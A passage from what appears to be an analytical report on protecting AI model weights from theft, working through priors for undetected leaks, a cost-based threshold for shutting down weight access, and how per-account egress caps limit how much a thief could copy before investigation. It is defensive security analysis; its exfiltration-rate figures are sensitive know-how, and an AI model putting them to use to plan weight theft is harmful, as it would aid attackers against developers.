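Even if an alert's error rates were known exactly, an analyst would still need to estimate the prior probability that the weights had been reached. RAND counted one clear case of an irreversible leak of a leading model, and possibly a second. The models came from Meta and Mistral, and the leaks became known because the weights circulated. A government that stole weights for its own use would have strong reason to keep the theft secret, so a count of known leaks could miss it.

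Suppose ten developers had each operated for three years without any secret theft becoming known. By the rule of thumb used earlier for detectors without false alarms, an annual rate as high as 10% per developer would still be plausible, even if every theft became known. Many thefts probably would not, since national security experts told RAND that the public never learned of the vast majority of the major state operations they knew about.

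RAND also says that most intrusions by persistent, well-resourced attackers go undiscovered for years. This claim needs better evidence, because the work RAND cites for it is about the lifetimes of undisclosed software flaws rather than intrusions. If the claim is right, a year without alerts should reassure a developer very little about such attackers.

A sensible approach is to calculate W for several priors, with separate figures for insiders, criminals and states. If the recommended response is the same for every prior, the developer doesn't need to decide which one is right.

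### When to shut down the store

Mc Carthy and colleagues' filter weighs two costs. Treating a malicious domain as safe loses data, and blocking a harmless one disrupts legitimate traffic. The same comparison gives a threshold for shutting down access to the weights. A shutdown is worthwhile if

p > cost of a needless shutdown / (cost of a needless shutdown + loss from a missed theft)

where p is the probability that the shutdown would prevent a theft.

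Suppose, for illustration, that a needless shutdown costs $10 million. The cost of training the model is a crude starting point for estimating the loss from a theft. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The harm from misuse of a stolen model could be far greater.

| Loss from a missed theft | Threshold for a shutdown |
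|---|---|
| $200 million | 4.8% |
| $1 billion | 1.0% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% |

In the example network, W is 16.1% after a cluster alert, which is above all three thresholds. At a loss of $10 billion, even the prior of 0.76% is above the threshold, so a developer following the rule would shut down before any alert, and no business can run that way. A developer in that position needs permanent changes that reduce the prior, such as fewer routes to the weights and a lower cap.

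W only approximates p, because a shutdown can't recover weights that a thief has already copied. If half of the attackers who have reached the weights have finished copying them, the chance that a shutdown could still stop such an attacker is only about 8%, rather than 16.1%. But after the alert there is also a 24% chance that an attacker holds the cluster account and has not yet reached the store. A shutdown would stop that attacker too, so the developer should add to the estimate of p the share of that 24% in which the attacker would otherwise succeed.

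Cheaper responses have lower thresholds. If cutting researchers' quotas for a week costs $100,000 and the loss would be $200 million, the cut is worthwhile at a probability of 0.05%. A developer could cut quotas after almost any alert and save the shutdown for stronger evidence.

The cap also determines whether there is time to investigate first. A monthly quota does not guarantee that time, because an attacker who controlled all 50 of RAND's accounts could use the whole month's 50 GB in one day, enough for 80% of a copy compressed 16-fold. If the developer also capped each account at about 33 MB a day, the attacker could copy only about 2.6% of the weights during a day's delay. RAND doubts that 1% of a model's weights would be useful to a thief, but warns that a quarter of some models might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. With the daily cap, it would be reasonable to wait a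 day for an analyst to investigate. If the attacker can send out a terabyte a day, as in Rinberg and colleagues' example without verification, they could copy the whole model before the analyst finishes.
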